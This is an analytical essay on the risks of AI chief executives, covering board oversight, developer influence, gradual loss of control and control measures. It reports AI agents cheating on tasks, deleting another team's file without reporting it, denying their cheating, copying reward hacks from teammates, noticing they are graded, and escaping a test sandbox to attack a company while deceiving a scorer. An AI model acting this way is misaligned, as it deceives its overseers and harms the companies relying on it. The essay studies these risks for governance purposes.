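Cheating is easier to measure than motives. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and publishes the results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent with instructions to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results, which are averages over 25 scenarios:

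| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Still, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so a board's choice of model matters a great deal.

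Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a large company whose agents completed 10,000 tasks a day would have 80 cases of cheating a day. The real rate might be lower if everyday work offers fewer shortcuts than the test, or higher if the agents recognised the test. Asking the agents whether they had cheated would not settle the question. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

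An AI chief executive might also manage hundreds of other agents, and cheating can spread among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had passed the check, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. The cheating carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A manager who catches a cheat should therefore remove it from the shared records, since rejecting it may not stop others from copying it.

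#### Are human executives any easier to trust?

Boards cannot see into a human executive's mind either, and in some ways an AI is easier to examine. Researchers can run thousands of tests on copies of it and partly monitor its internal activity, which no board can do with a job candidate. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

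Boards understand human motives much better than an AI's. Most executives want money and status and are afraid of prison, so a board can pay them in shares and the courts can punish them. Nobody knows whether comparable incentives would work on an AI. Mistakes could also spread further, because a dishonest chief executive usually harms only one company, while a flaw in a popular model could harm every company that had appointed it.

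Suppose that in the invented company, where the AI's better decisions are worth $100 million a year, a serious betrayal by the chief executive would cost $5 billion. If human chief executives commit one in 1% of years, the AI is the better choice on average as long as it does so in fewer than 3% of years. To be 95% confident of that, the board would need about 100 years of service without a betrayal. A hundred companies could provide this in one year, but only if the risk in each were independent of the others. If the AI behaved well only until it had enough power, all hundred companies could get through the first year without a betrayal and then be betrayed in the second.

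The board has to limit what a disloyal AI could do, whatever its record. If spending limits and human approval reduced the cost of a betrayal to $500 million, the AI would be the better choice even if it betrayed the company in 15% of years and the human never did. No board would appoint such an AI, but this example shows why it may be easier to limit the damage from a betrayal than to prove that none will happen.

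### The developer behind the AI

An AI's developer can change the model after the board has appointed it, a kind of control that a human director's former employer does not have. The developer might make changes to fix a fault or meet a government's demands, and it might also have a commercial interest in the company's decisions.

In the interview with Cowen, Altman discussed a planned arrangement for people to buy from Walmart through ChatGPT. Cowen asked whether Amazon would join or resist, and Altman said that he would fight back in Amazon's position. If Amazon's board had included an OpenAI model at the time, the model would have voted on whether to compete with its own developer. A human director with such a conflict would normally withdraw from the decision. An AI could do the same, but if AI is changing the whole industry, it would have to withdraw from many of the most important decisions.

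A small bias would be hard to detect. Suppose an AI chooses between its developer's products and equally good alternatives 40 times a year, and picks the developer's 60% of the time instead of 50%. The company would need about 150 of these choices to have an 80% chance of noticing the bias, which would take almost four years. The bias could also be unintentional, because the model might have learned from more text praising its developer's products than criticising them.

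Rival companies might also appoint the same model. US competition law generally prevents one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors, partly because that person could help them coordinate prices or pass secrets between them. Two copies of an AI might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the other would charge from what it would charge itself. In the simulated market of *CEO Arena*, putting GPT-6 Astra in charge of one company raised the combined results of its seven rivals. Shareholders might welcome that, but if it happened because companies competed less on price, customers would pay more. The model's developer might also be able to see both companies' confidential plans.

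Developers have a strong reason to stay neutral, because customers who discovered a bias would leave. Altman said that if ChatGPT took money to recommend a worse hotel over a better one, it would probably be "catastrophic" for its relationship with users. This incentive gives some protection against blatant favouritism, but less against a bias that takes four years to notice.

A company can protect itself better by running its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download it. The developer could not then alter or withdraw that copy, though any bias from its training would remain. But the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, as Faisal reports, so a board might currently have to choose between a more honest model that its developer can change and a less honest one that the company controls. A contract that fixes the version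 and requires notice of any change is a reasonable compromise, if the company can check that the developer keeps to it.

### Can the board take its power back?

A board that appoints an AI chief executive can keep the legal right to dismiss it, but whether the board can use that right depends on who could take over. Suppose a company has 40 managers capable of running a major division, and 15% of them leave each year. If the company stops training replacements because the AI does the work, it will have about 18 of these managers left after five years and 8 after ten, and those who remain will be out of practice.

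Companies may stop training people before an AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a job looks likely to disappear, employers have less reason to teach it and young people have less reason to learn it, which makes the company more dependent on the AI when it arrives. A company that had stopped training managers could hire experienced ones from another company, but not if the whole industry had stopped training them.

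The problem also exists with human chief executives, who often surround themselves with loyal managers and delay choosing a successor. But they eventually retire, which forces the board to think about who comes next. An AI never has to retire, and every upgrade may involve it more deeply in the business.

A company could keep its people in practice by leaving a few divisions under human management, which would also give it something to compare the AI with. It could also rehearse taking back control, for instance by having managers run the whole business without the AI for one week each year. These measures would cost money, and competitors that skipped them would have slightly higher profits until something went wrong. Boards accept similar costs for insurance and back-up data centres, so the expense is not a convincing reason to skip them.

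Practised managers would be little use if the AI could get round its controls. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents were being tested on hacking, so they were far more likely to attack a computer system than an AI managing a shoe company would be. But the escape shows that a board should not rely on a restriction just because the AI's supplier has described it.

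### Losing control one step at a time

A company might put an AI in charge gradually, without ever voting to do so. Imagine a retailer that first uses AI to forecast sales. The forecasts are good and staff never reject the orders it proposes, so the retailer lets it order stock. The next year it also sets prices, since they depend on the stock. Managers start asking it which shops to close, and the board sees an analysis that only the AI could have produced in time. Each step is sensible and saves money. After six years the directors still vote on everything, but the AI has real authority over most of the business.

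Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen to society as a whole, without a sudden improvement in AI or any AI seeking power. In their account, people keep institutions working for human purposes openly, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and also by being needed. An economy that depends on human workers has to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and able to buy things. If AI did the work, this second kind of influence would disappear, often without anyone noticing, because it has never been absent before. They warn that the outcome could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

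The argument applies directly to companies. An executive who wants to hide a safety defect today needs engineers to keep quiet, accountants to adjust the figures and lawyers to ignore it. Any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents did all these jobs, the company would lose this safeguard, which does not appear in any governance code. It might gain another if developers trained agents to refuse illegal orders, but then the developers would decide which orders the company could carry out.

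There are good reasons to doubt that the process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a chain of plausible arguments and does not measure how quickly companies are losing control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments could also intervene, for instance by reserving certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so people could not count on politics to correct the economy.

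Their weaker claim, that a company can lose control without deciding to, is much easier to accept. This can happen whenever the AI is useful and managers are busy, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts it even when the subordinates are human. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a related fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A board in that position could keep all its current legal powers but not know how to use them.

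A company can see how far control is drifting to the AI by listing each year which decisions people still make, how often they depart from the AI's recommendation, and what happens when they do. If managers have approved 5,000 recommendations in a row, the board should either openly accept that the AI is making those decisions or find out whether anyone is still checking them.

### Would people accept an AI boss?

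In a July 2026 podcast interview, Altman said that people "don't really want an AI CEO" because the world wants to know about the person responsible for a company's decisions. *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, The Next Web's article on the interview, treats this as a reversal and notes that it suits Altman to reassure people who worry about AI taking their jobs.

The change is smaller than it looks. Altman had already told Cowen that people trust other people much more than AI, "even if that's irrational", and that society might take a long time to get comfortable with AI leaders. He also suggested he could stay on as OpenAI's public face while an AI made the decisions. His opinion of AI's abilities did change. In 2025 he thought AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" at most decisions, but by July 2026 he said AIs "really deeply struggle" with a kind of judgement that people are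 very good at.

The survey evidence is consistent with Altman's later statement. Sandle (2026), in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, reports that Canadians are cautious about giving executive jobs to algorithms. Sandle expects wide acceptance of AI that improves decisions, but warns that replacing executives entirely could harm a company's reputation enough to outweigh the gain in efficiency. People may not act on what they tell a survey, since many customers could not name the chief executive of the company that made their phone. Employees would have more reason to care, although the shop assistant at the AI-run store in San Francisco called his boss a "decent manager".

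But even a small customer reaction could be expensive. If 2% of the invented company's customers left because its chief executive was an AI, it would lose $400 million in revenue. If it made 30 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales, it would lose $120 million in profit, more than the AI's better decisions would earn. Competition would then favour companies with human chief executives, at least until customers got used to AI ones.

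A company might try to avoid this by putting a person in front of the AI. Two management professors, in an article republished by Stuff, compare the idea with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Altman's plan would reverse this by hiding a machine behind a person. The professors also argue that an AI can only imitate the empathy and ethical judgement that people expect of a leader. They are more confident of this than anyone can be at present, and some human chief executives only imitate empathy too. Their objection to the disguise is stronger, because people who want to know who is responsible for a decision would get a false answer, and the person in front might be legally accountable for decisions they had no power to change.

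Preferring a human leader may also be rational. A human chief executive who closes a factory can visit the town, answer questions and be ashamed. Some of the 800 people who lose their jobs may value that, even if an AI would have made the same decision. Others might prefer an AI that would have kept the factory open by running it better. How much a human leader matters therefore depends on how much better the AI is.

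### Should people decide even when they decide worse?

In late November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills had reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

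Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Castro's account, he argued that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and compared rule by AI with autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made faster decisions. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

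Amodei also accused rival executives of using phrases like "human control" as slogans without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. The criticism is fair, and it applies to Anthropic too, since all these companies sell systems that automate more and more decisions.

Running a company falls between Amodei's two categories. Shareholders choose to invest and can sell their shares, so if they want an AI chief executive, respecting their self-determination is a reason to allow it. That reason is weaker when the choice also affects employees who cannot easily find other work, or a town with one large employer. It is weaker still when the company controls a country's electricity or payments, since a chief executive's decisions resemble government more as the company gets larger.

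AI developers have an extra reason not to appoint an AI chief executive. Amodei warned that if AI builds its own successors with too little human supervision, its abilities could grow faster than people can control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decides how the company builds and tests its next models. An AI in his job would supervise the development of its own successors, so OpenAI would be one of the worst places to try out the first AI chief executive of a big company, even if the AI ran the finances well. Altman told a conference in November that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea".

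Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". They should treat an AI like any employee with access to important systems, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. That means giving it an identity and limited permissions, recording what it does, and containing the damage it could cause. A developer's assurances do not relieve the company of responsibility. Constantin reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026) that Nadella's seven rules include an emergency brake and the advice to "trust the model the least".

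How capable someone is and how much power they should have are separate questions, and different people answer them. Companies already apply this principle to employees. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of a brilliant analyst, who is not given the right to sign payments from the company's main account just for being brilliant. The advice to treat AI the same way is sound, though Microsoft would profit if companies followed it, because it sells software for managing and securing AI.

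Nadella's approach fits an AI adviser easily, and an AI director fairly well, because the other directors can outvote it. It fits an AI chief executive less well, because that job requires using broad authority quickly. If people had to approve every important action, the company would lose much of the speed that made the AI attractive, and if they approved everything automatically, their approval would not protect the company. As in a staged trial, the AI could make easily reversed decisions alone, but a person would have to approve the rest, such as selling a division or closing the last factory.
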